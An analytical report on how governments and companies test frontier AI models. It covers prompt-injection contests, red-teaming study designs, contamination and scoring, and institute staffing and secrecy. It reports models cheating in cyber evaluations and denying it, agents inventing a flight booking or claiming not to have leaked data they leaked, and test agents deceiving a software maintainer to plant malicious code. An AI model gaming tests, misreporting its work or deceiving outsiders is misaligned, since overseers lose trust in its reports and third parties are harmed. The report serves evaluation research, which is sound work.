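Contests become more useful when the organisers keep the attacks and try them on later models. Gray Swan has done this with 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests. The attacks use instructions hidden on a web page or in a file to turn an AI agent against its user. OpenAI reports that when Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts at each scenario, at least one succeeded in an estimated 27.0% of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra.

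This is a proper comparison of two products on the same attacks, and the newer one did much better. But it doesn't show that the contests caused the improvement. OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker, which can generate far more attacks than any contest, and that training probably accounts for most of the improvement. The result also doesn't guarantee that the newer product will resist new attacks.

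### How to find out whether testing works

The public evidence includes no comparison with similar products that governments did not test, no retests of the faults that testers reported, and no data on harm after release. Governments and companies could supply much of this at little cost.

They could start with a public register of serious faults. Each entry would give the date of the report, the severity, the date of the fix, and the result of a second attack by someone not involved in the fix. It wouldn't need to explain how the attack worked. OpenAI already disclosed about half of this information for ChatGPT Agent when it reported a fix in "one business day". After a year or two, anyone could see how many fixes had held and whether the same faults had returned in the next model.

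A register wouldn't show whether the company would have found the faults by itself. To learn that, the company and the government could search the same version of a product separately and then compare their lists. Suppose that the company finds 30 faults, the government finds 12, and eight appear on both lists. The government has contributed four faults that the company missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number:

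30 × 12 / 8 = 45.

The two teams have found 34 faults between them, so about 11 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults. The calculation works only if the teams don't share information beforehand. Anthropic gave its testers a list of known weaknesses, which saved them time but would have made this calculation invalid. A sensible compromise would be to keep the teams apart for the first week and then let them cooperate.

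The best evidence that government testing makes products safer would come from an experiment that randomly chooses what the government tests. There are too few frontier models to randomize by model, and it would be wrong to leave a dangerous model untested for the sake of a study. Researchers could instead randomly choose which risks the government tests for in each model. They would exclude weapons and other catastrophic risks, which the government should always test for, and list 20 lesser ones, such as helping with a particular type of fraud or revealing personal data.

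The company would first finish its own tests of all 20 areas. A random draw would then pick ten for government red-teaming before the launch. Afterwards, a separate team that didn't know which ten had been picked would spend up to five hours on each area, trying to defeat its safeguards with new attacks.

With ten models, the study would cover 100 areas that the government had tested and 100 that it had not. Suppose that the separate team succeeds in 40 of the tested areas and 60 of the others. The standard error of the difference is

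√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 6.9 percentage points,

so a gap of 20 points would be convincing. If government testing really lowered the success rate from 60% to 40%, a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing areas within the same model also removes the problem that careful companies invite more testing. The study would probably understate the benefit, because a fix in one area can strengthen the others. Repeating the attacks three months later would show whether the gains had lasted.

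Real harm is harder to measure. If a company improves its monitoring, it will catch more misuse, so its incident count will rise even as the product becomes safer. Investigators would have to review random samples of conversations from before and after a fix, using the same method for both. No such study is possible for the worst dangers, such as biological attacks, because they are too rare for anyone to detect a decline. Governments will have to keep relying on measures such as the time an expert needs to get past the safeguards.

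An experiment would be easiest to run with ordinary application developers, because there are so many of them. If 60 suppliers of clinic booking assistants applied to a public testing scheme that had room for 30, the organisers could pick the first 30 by lottery and test the rest six months later. Just before the second group was tested, an independent tester would run the same undisclosed questions and attacks on all 60 assistants and count how many revealed a patient's appointments.

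## Whether the test results can be trusted

Any comparison of tested and untested products depends on the tests measuring what they are supposed to. A tester can choose sensible questions, run them without technical faults and report an honest margin of error, yet still publish a misleading score, for example if the model found a way around the task or had seen the questions before.

### Models that cheat

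In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that models had cheated without being prompted to in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which were capture-the-flag exercises. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal through an action that is outside the task or against the rules. Searching the web for a solution counts as cheating, as does attacking the computer that runs the test, but hacking the target doesn't, because that is the task.

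UK AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, so the institute thinks how a company trains its model matters a great deal. The true rates are probably somewhat higher than the published ones, because another AI model counted the cases and may have missed some.

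When asked what they had done, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often left out the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

UK AISI has staff read the records of its published capability tests to check whether cheating has inflated the scores. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has got away with cheating in those results. This is somewhat reassuring, but the institute would believe the same if a model had cheated without anyone noticing.

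A tester who finds cheating also has to decide how to correct the score. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, but ten of those successes came from cheating. Counting those ten as failures gives a score of 40%. Leaving them out gives 40 out of 90, or 44%. The lower score is right if the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, and the higher one is right if they were no harder than the rest. The tester can't know which is closer, so a good report gives the number of cheating attempts along with the score.

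Ordinary companies have the same problem. If a bank tells an AI agent to resolve customers' complaints and then counts how many are marked "resolved", the agent can get a perfect score by changing the labels.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested. It might be more careful than usual, or less careful because it treats the situation as fake. In either case, the result is a poor guide to how it will treat customers.

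Test designers have sometimes made it easy for AI agents to notice that they are being tested. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes earlier tests that used email addresses such as bob@example.com and phone numbers such as 123-45678-9, and agents tended to assume that the whole situation was artificial. When Singapore and Korea designed new tests together, they used realistic names and data and hid signs that the websites were running on a local computer.

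After that, agents rarely mentioned being in a test. In the final round, they did so in only one of the twelve scenarios, which was booking a flight. One agent had trouble with a card payment, decided that the website was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site and made up a reservation.

But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers don't yet have a settled way to measure this, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends reporting any signs of recognition with the results.

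It may be impossible to remove every clue that a model is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and took steps to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. The practical answer for a company is to keep checking a sample of real conversations after launch, when there is no test for the model to recognise.

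### Leaked questions and over-adjusted tests

Contamination is hard to measure from outside because few developers let testers search their training data. NAAIMES warns that a model may score too high even if it has seen only the format of a test, but gives no figure for the size of this effect. It advises keeping questions or answers private.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro provides some indirect evidence of contamination, because the model kept up with Opus 4.6 on public science questions but not on an unpublished programming test. The model could also just be better at science than at programming, so the comparison doesn't show whether contamination caused the gap.

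A better method is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see how far the score falls. Suppose that a model gets 90% on the public questions and 80% on the new ones. If it has memorised a share *c* of the public questions, and would get 80% of the others right, then

*c* = (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5.

A fall of only ten points could therefore mean that the model had memorised half the test. But it is difficult to ensure that the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

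Even a model trained on clean data can look up the answers during a test if it has internet access, so NAAIMES advises testers to switch that access off unless the task needs it.

Testers can also distort the results themselves. They normally try several wordings of the instructions to find out what a model can do. If they pick the wording that scores best on their 200 questions and report that score, it will be too high, because some of the improvement is luck. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final score.

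This makes the final score less precise. With 200 questions, it would be based on 40 to 60 of them. A model that answered half of 50 questions correctly would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. NAAIMES acknowledges that its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and a tester with few questions may do better to write more.

### Attempts, computing power and language

Two honest testers can report very different scores for the same model because they score repeated attempts differently. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly and tries each question five times, independently. Its score is 40% if the tester averages all the attempts, 32% if most of the five must be right, and 92% if one right answer is enough.

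Either figure can be the right one to use. The 92% suits a test of dangerous abilities, since an attacker can keep trying, while a clinic whose patients usually ask once should look at the 40%. A company that sees only "92%" in a sales brochure can't tell whether it refers to repeated attempts or a single one.

Testers also limit how much computing power an agent may use. The AI Security Institute found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. The choice of tools also affects the results, because an agent that can run code or search the web can do things the same model can't do in a plain conversation.

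Test results can also depend on which company hosts the model. Hosts sometimes compress a model to save money, or limit how much text it can handle, so the same model may perform differently on two services. NAAIMES advises testers to check that early results roughly match the developer's published scores, and to investigate if they don't. The bank should test its chatbot through the same host its customers will use.

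A good result in English may not carry over to other languages. In Singapore's 2026 red-teaming challenge, people from 14 countries tested whether AI applications leaked data in English and in regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to a summary published alongside Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

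### The Korean-Singaporean test of AI agents

In 2026 the safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore tested whether AI agents leak sensitive information during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes twelve scenarios, six from each institute. In one, an agent schedules a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting include a remark about possibly suing the other company, which the agent should send only to people at its own company.

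Each institute ran all twelve scenarios ten times with each of three agents, A, B and C, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model simulated the human user and graded the results. For each task, it answered 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had done the work correctly and whether the agent had protected the data.

The agents met 74% to 94% of the individual requirements for correctness and 80% to 100% of those for safety, depending on the agent, the institute and the set of scenarios. But they completed only 15% to 58% of runs without any mistake. These figures are compatible because small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that meets each of ten independent requirements 90% of the time will meet all ten only 35% of the time.

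The tests showed that an agent can do its job well and still fail to protect data. In one scenario, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands details about the supplier. In Singapore's runs, agents A and C handled the delivery query correctly every time, but also revealed something they shouldn't have every time. Agent B made a few mistakes with the query but never leaked anything. A company that measured only completed tasks would have wrongly chosen A or C over B.

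An agent can look safe because it is incompetent. For example, if it never sends an email, it can't send it to the wrong person. The institutes therefore left out any safety requirement that an agent never had the chance to break, and reported how many they left out. In an earlier round with different models, Korea left out 82% of the safety requirements for the weakest agent, so its safety score of 60% was based on only 47 checks.

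Some agents also claimed to have done work they had not done. In the flight-booking scenario, an agent said it could see a payment confirmation, although the website had not shown one. It then put two flights in the calendar and told the user that the booking was complete. Another agent recognised that it must not tell a customer about internal warnings on the customer's account, but it did so anyway and then reported that it had not.

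The institutes caught these cases because they had a record of every action. A customer would have seen only a confirmation, so a clinic that uses an agent for bookings should check the calendar rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did.

### What two institutes learned by running the same test

The institutes agreed on the tasks and the marking but built their software separately. Korea used Inspect, and Singapore used its own system. If both got the same results, those results were less likely to be caused by one team's programming. The table gives Baek and colleagues' figures for the share of runs with no mistake in either correctness or safety.

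| Agent and scenarios | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A, Singaporean scenarios | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B, Singaporean scenarios | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C, Singaporean scenarios | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| A, Korean scenarios | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B, Korean scenarios | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C, Korean scenarios | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of results are within five points of each other, and both institutes ranked the agents in the same order. Part of the remaining difference arises because Singapore left out 17 runs that hit a length limit, while Korea had no such runs. Counting those runs as failures shrinks the gaps in the Korean scenarios to less than two points.

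The exception is agent B in the Singaporean scenarios, where the gap is 23 points. The margin of error on that gap is about 17 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but chance remains possible because this is the largest of six differences. A difference between the two set-ups probably affected how well the agent worked. The institutes also disagreed about which agent was best at doing the tasks correctly. A buyer who saw only one institute's report could not have known that these results were less reliable than the others.

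The institutes' results differed much more in the earlier round, which Singapore AISI published in January. Singapore found that the best agent completed 39% of runs without a mistake, while Korea found 8%. The institutes blamed the gap on differences in their set-ups. They then refined the tests, and the later results were much closer, although the change of models may also have helped. Even in January, both institutes ranked the three agents in the same order, which suggests that rankings are easier to reproduce than scores.

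The marking also improved. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs in each round. In January they disagreed with the AI marker on 18% of the safety questions at both institutes. By June the figure was below 1% in Singapore and about 5% in Korea. Most of the remaining disagreements were about interpretation. In one case an agent had read only the titles of some confidential reports, and the marker credited it with keeping their contents safe. The human reviewer reasonably objected that the agent had not been tested on that point.

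The model that played the user also caused errors. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, it stopped acting as the user and started offering to help the agent. In a Korean scenario, an agent said it couldn't find the booking details, and the simulated customer made some up. An agent can therefore fail because of a fault in the test, and people can only discover this by reading the record.

### Attempts to agree on method

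Two institutes that worked closely together got 39% and 8%, so unrelated testers are unlikely to get comparable results without common rules. NAAIMES began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now focuses on measurement methods.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement, published in February 2026. Testers should decide beforehand what they want to learn, explain their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also check the records for faults, describe each test separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. Depending on its purpose, a test should reflect either a model's best performance or its ordinary use, and it should consider different languages and cultures.

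Hardly anyone would object to these principles, which is partly why ten members could agree on them. The questions they left open are more difficult:

- whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what to measure first when money and staff are short
- how much to publish about dangerous abilities
- how far reports should follow a fixed template
- how to test a finished system, as opposed to the model inside it

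UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises some answers that members have since proposed. Canada's institute wants testers to publish as much as possible but withhold dangerous details and material that could contaminate later tests. France's institute suggests asking which decision a test will inform, then running a quick test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments for finished systems, and measures that cover both the result and how the system reached it.

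The network's first detailed guidance followed in July. It contains the advice on contamination, settings and cheating described above, and is useful for anyone running ready-made question sets. But it leaves out red-teaming, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, which are the areas where a company most needs help. The network says it will pay particular attention to agents next.

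In August 2026 NIST published a draft, NIST AI 200-2, to help an organisation design an assessment for its own purposes. The draft was open for public comment until 6 October. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) defines "TEVV" as test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation first sets out its goals, then defines what to measure, builds the tests, runs them, and questions what the results mean.

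A clinic using this method might start with the goal that patients get the right appointments and learn nothing about one another. It would then choose tests for each part of that goal, such as simulated bookings, red-team attacks and a trial with real receptionists.

The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks (2026), a risk consultant, welcomes this in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* and points to the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A developer who trains a model to do well on a particular benchmark may improve the score without improving the product.

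A company can follow the method faithfully and still choose easy tests, and two companies' results won't be comparable. The network's guidance better suits a buyer choosing between models, who needs common tests with common settings. NIST's draft better suits a company deciding whether to launch its own product, which needs tests designed for that product.

### When a test harms outsiders

Realistic tests are more informative, but they can also be more dangerous. UK AISI had given internet access to the agents that acted against real people and organisations in July 2026, because it wanted them to have what a human attacker would have and because they needed to download tools. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

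The institute found no evidence of lasting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The activity took place between 25 and 28 July, so it may have gone on for up to three days before the security team noticed.

The UK AI Security Institute identified several causes of the agents' behaviour. The agents were very persistent, nobody had told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet, and the developers' own filters were off. Mistakes in the instructions also led some agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. These mistakes can't be the whole explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had what they needed.

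The institute had described a warning sign in its report on cheating, published a week earlier. After it accidentally made a task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's test systems. The institute then made those systems more secure, but it kept giving agents open access to the internet in its cyber tests. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered this risk quickly enough as models improved.

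Besides requiring a reason for internet access and monitoring tests as they run, UK AISI is now limiting which parts of the internet agents can reach in its simulated networks. It is also checking that tasks can be solved in the intended way and searching past tests for similar behaviour, and it plans an independent review with METR. The new limits could make the tests a little less realistic, and later scores may not be strictly comparable with earlier ones.

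The incident also affected the measurements. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, although the usual margin of error assumes they are.

Companies' own tests have gone wrong in similar ways. Anthropic found four incidents in which an outside partner's tests told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a test can therefore do more damage than one that correctly recognises a test.

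### What to conclude from a good result and a bad one

A bad result usually tells a company more than a good one. Suppose that a clinic thinks its assistant is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe assistant would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and an unsafe one would pass 30% of the time. If the assistant passes, the chance that it is safe rises from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30) = 76%.

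If it fails, the chance that it is unsafe rises to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05), or 93%.

Cheating and leaked questions make this difference larger, because they help unsafe products pass. If an unsafe assistant passed 60% of the time, a pass would leave the clinic only 61% sure that the assistant was safe, while a fail would still make it 89% sure that the assistant was unsafe.

After a good result, the clinic should find out exactly what passed. Marks suggests asking what the testers wanted to learn, why they chose those measurements, what assumptions affected the results and what they didn't test. The clinic should also ask whether anyone read the records. If the answers are satisfactory, it can reasonably launch the assistant for the tasks the test covered. It should still limit what the assistant can do, so that any fault the test missed does less damage.

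A low score on a test of dangerous abilities needs even more caution, because it may only mean that the testers gave the model too few attempts or too little computing power.

After a bad result, someone should read the record before anyone changes the product. If a tool was broken or the simulated patient talked nonsense, the clinic should repair the test and run it again. If the assistant did reveal a patient's appointment, the clinic should fix the fault and test the assistant with new questions.

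## Whether governments have the staff, access and independence to test

Reading test records, writing new questions and repeating failed runs take skilled staff and a lot of computing power. In September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of South Korea's National Assembly, published figures on the staff and computing power of the main institutes. Korea's AI Safety Institute has seven people in its evaluation office, six to test models and one who works on law and standards, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*.

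| Country | Staff | Planned staff | Annual budget | Approximate dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | – | 8.9 billion won | $6 million |
| United States | 34 | 80 | 23.2 billion won | $16 million |
| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, eventually 200 | Over 80 billion won | Over $56 million |
| Britain | About 200, more than 100 of them technical | – | 121.6 billion won | $85 million |

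Lee wants more money and independence for the Korean institute, and his comparison exaggerates how small it is. He sets the six Koreans who test models against the entire staff of 200 in Britain. A fairer comparison is six against a little over 100. The Korean numbers are probably right because they come from the science ministry and the institute, but Lee's office got the foreign numbers second-hand.

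Other accounts differ from his. The Star put the British staff at roughly 100 in May, perhaps counting only technical staff. ABC News put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, well below Lee's figure, and said this was about an eighth of the British budget. That implies about $80 million for Britain, close to Lee's figure. The £360 million that The Star gives for the British institute must cover several years. Japan's figure includes a supplementary budget and comes to about $1.8 million per current employee, so it probably pays for much more than the people in the table.

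Even after these corrections, Britain has far more testers than any other government, and Korea has the fewest. Kim Myung-joo, who runs the Korean institute, agrees that Britain is ahead.

### What the shortages prevent

The Korean institute evaluated its 42 models in 16 months. If it had six evaluators throughout, each model got about 2.3 months of one person's time. The British institute tested just over 30 models in its first two years. If it had an average of 50 technical staff who spent half their time on testing, each model got about 20 months of one person's time. The British staffing figures are guesses, but even if they are too high by half, the gap is large. Two months of one person's time is enough to run ready-made questions and read many of the answers, but hardly enough to invent new attacks on a well-defended model.

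A team of six has to cover hacking, biological risks and ways around safeguards, so a single resignation could leave it with nobody who understands one of those subjects.

A bigger budget helps only if the institute can hire. The British institute pays at most £145,000 a year to staff below its senior leaders, according to The Star, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. In the United States, the planned expansion looks expensive. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, 80 would cost $20 million, twice the allocation ABC News reported. Korea may also have too few specialists to hire. Park Ji-hwan, head of the Korean firm ThinkforBL, told 김 that the country trains people in AI, chips and security but has no proper programme for specialists in AI reliability. His firm sells such training, so he has a commercial interest in making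 this complaint, but it is plausible.

The Korean institute has five servers, two of them rented, with graphics processors, the chips that run large models. Lee's office said this was too little to properly test models with trillions of parameters, or models running without safeguards. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters needs two terabytes of memory. A common type of server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 0.64 terabytes in total. If the institute's servers are of this type, one copy of the model would need four of the five. The institute could compress the model to use less memory, but it would then be testing a slightly different model. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model usually involves some retraining, which takes more memory than running the model.

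The British institute has priority access to national computing facilities worth £1.5 billion. Computing power matters less for testing closed models, because they run on the developer's machines, but testers need the developer's permission.

### Access that depends on consent

By August 2026 the Korean institute had not tested any model before its release, according to Money Today. Korea has no law requiring companies to hand over unreleased models, so hiring more staff would not directly give the institute access. More experts could help indirectly, because a company has more reason to share its model with testers who might find something its own staff missed. Korea's 2026 agreements with American developers might also eventually lead to access.

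Governments also need time to test. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, praised the cut in the American review period from 90 days to 30 because it let companies take part "without delaying new model releases", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, asked what the government proposed to do with a model in those 30 days. The government could look for faults while the developer can still fix them, but only if it has testers free on the first day.

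A tester who needs a company's consent may go easy on it, even if the company never makes a threat. Suppose an institute tests four of a company's models a year and thinks a harsh report has a one in five chance of suspending its access for two years. If it published the report, it would lose 1.6 future tests on average (0.2 × 8). The institute could sincerely decide that it would serve the public better by wording the report mildly, leaving out the product's name or waiting until the company has fixed the fault.

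These choices often also have a better justification, which makes it hard to tell when testers are being lenient with a company. When British testers got weapons information out of a commercial chatbot in front of a reporter, the newspaper agreed to withhold the product's name for safety reasons. That was sensible, because readers might have tried to copy the attack, but it also spared the company some embarrassment and left its customers unaware of the problem.

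The institutes reply that cooperation gets faults fixed. Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, said companies "actually strengthen their system with us". In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Chris Fall, then director of America's CAISI, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential and said agreements with more companies would help his centre work in the public interest at a larger scale.

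Any tester would say the same, so the British institute's record is a better defence. In September 2026 it reported publicly that GPT-6 Astra had attacked outsiders in simulations, which contradicted what OpenAI had said about the model at launch. Ten weeks later it published tests of the next version with the safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have run without OpenAI's help. At least in this case, an unwelcome report did not end the relationship. But outsiders can't tell how many reports an institute has softened or never published.

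CAISI's record is less reassuring. Its recent published assessments are all of Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without anyone's consent. This could be because CAISI is reluctant to publish results on models it needs consent to test, or because it has orders to assess foreign rivals.

### What Korea has published

In May 2026 the Korean institute published a list of the 42 models it had tested. The list gave the subjects of the tests but no results, according to 이. Only the result for Kakao's Kanana was already public. Some people had begun to question the institute's purpose, which is understandable given how few results it had published.

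People in the industry suspected that detailed scores were withheld because they might have shown how far Korean foundation models trailed the American ones. The science ministry, which oversees the institute, also sponsors a project to develop the Korean models. If the suspicion is correct, the secrecy protected an industrial policy and had little to do with dangerous knowledge.

The institute's June report with Singapore was its first to include detailed figures, although it identified the AI agents only as A, B and C. Kim then promised to publish future results as fully as possible unless the company refused. In August the ministry defended Korea's record, telling Money Today that governments very rarely published evaluations of commercial models and that Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States. This was out of date, because the British institute had by then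 published its own results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and CAISI had published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### The lawsuit over the American framework

The American framework for testing models before release is a more serious case, because the government has kept the rules themselves secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August 2026, and on 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get them, without outside oversight, and that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) asked for a quick response because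 the value of the records "is measured in weeks" and new models were already going through the review.

The group also says the government set up the process without any legal authority. That is too strong, since a published executive order called for the framework, though it is fair to ask whether the president could do this without Congress.

In mid-September the government sent 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) called the disclosure "very" partial in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 documents it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite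 a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

The 30 documents total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself. Another is a seven-page draft executive order, which the government withheld as legal advice and internal discussion. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government said disclosure could do "grave damage to national security", and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists.

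There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Thieves could use a list of organisations with early access to work out where to look for a powerful model, and competitors could use it to identify a company's customers. There are also strong reasons to withhold the details of attacks that work, unpublished test questions, and the score at which a model counts as dangerous.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for the rules of the process. A hacker gains nothing from knowing who reviews a model, how a company can object to a decision, or what happens if the review runs late. The government says it could not release even part of the seven pages, which is hard to believe of a whole framework. In August, senators suggested a better way to handle a similar problem. The U.S. Senate (2026) letter to the administration about access to AI models asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified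 annex if necessary. It also called for Congress and the administration to develop a public framework in law.

Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large AI companies saw the framework in advance, while open-source developers mostly did not. The harm to open-source developers is reduced because the framework leaves out open-weight models. A start-up planning a powerful closed model is worse off, because it can't design its launch around rules that its larger rivals have read.

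More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its partners warned that a lack of accountability would "likely lead to a loss of public trust". If outsiders can't see the rules, a company gets little credit for passing and can plausibly blame politics if it fails.

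CAISI has also disclosed less about its work. A week after the Commerce Department announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, the department removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the president's order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI still published assessments of Chinese models in July. By November it had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

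Published findings help other researchers build better tests, as Budd argued. The government could publish the scores but withhold the dangerous details, as the British institute does.

### Who controls the testers

The Korean institute is part of ETRI, a public research body, and has limited control over its hiring and budget. Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent and give it power over both. This would probably help with recruitment, since the institute could set its own priorities, but it would not make foreign companies hand over unreleased models. The amendment also might not free the institute from the science ministry, which has Korean models of its own to promote. To do that, the law would have to protect the director from dismissal over an unwelcome result and let the institute publish without the ministry's approval.

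Britain's institute is part of a government department, yet it has published awkward findings about companies the government would like to attract. Formal independence may therefore matter less than whether ministers interfere with the testers. But the British arrangement depends on habit, and a future minister could change it.

The American centre shows how quickly that can happen. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director in April 2026 and lost the job within days. Accounts of his departure differ. ABC News wrote that the government fired him, while Axios wrote that it had reportedly pushed him out after four days. The conservative Daily Signal described a change of plan in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) and withdrew its statement that Burns would leave the centre altogether. The reason was reportedly his past at Anthropic,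 with which the administration was in dispute, according to a Washington Post story cited in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026).

His successor, Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could then alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be true, but the extra money would not be worth it if nobody believed the centre's results.

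Political control can also work against a company. In March the defence secretary moved to remove Anthropic from military work after a dispute over safety limits, while the NSA kept working with the company. Under the June order, the head of the NSA decides which models the government should examine before release. A company in Anthropic's position would reasonably want proof that a bad test result was unrelated to the dispute, but the government cannot provide it if the rules are secret.

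Staff moving between companies and institutes creates another conflict of interest. The British institute employs people who used to work at OpenAI and Google, and some staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Someone who hopes to work for OpenAI later has a reason to test its models less rigorously. But an institute that refused to hire people from AI companies would have few staff who understood how frontier models work.

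Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, dealt with his own conflict of interest by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The sale was a costly way to show good faith, because the company was worth about $4 billion in early 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. Most conflicts cost less to manage. An institute could publish its testers' financial interests, keep them away from a former employer's models for a year or two, and make them wait before joining a company they had tested. The waiting period would put off some recruits, a real drawback for an institute that already pays far less than industry.

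### Private, shared and neutral testing

Private evaluators can pay market salaries, and a president can't dismiss their directors. But if a developer chooses and pays its own evaluator, the evaluator depends on the company even more than a public institute does. To avoid this, developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators.

Сизов reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has called for an independent industry body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA has power because American law requires most brokerages to join it and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI version would have the same problem as the institutes, since any company that disliked the tests could leave.

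Technology may reduce the need for governments and developers to trust each other. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit group, according to NIST. OpenMined develops software for analysing data that its owner keeps private. Such software could in principle let a government run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material, though someone would still have to decide what to publish.

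Governments can also share the work. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI proposed using the international network of institutes to share test results and agree on common criteria, according to *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* (김, 2026). OpenAI would benefit because one accepted test is cheaper than ten. Korea might benefit more, because its six evaluators could specialise in Korean-language tests and rely on Britain's results for hacking. A company would also find it harder to punish an institute for a critical report if cutting off that institute meant offending all the others.

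An institute can't share findings about an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and governments may object too. In September, the US government reportedly asked American companies to keep new models from British testers. Another risk is that the companies end up writing the test criteria. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at ETRI, told Kim that OpenAI and Anthropic often use the word "standard", but that producing a document is different from giving it authority.

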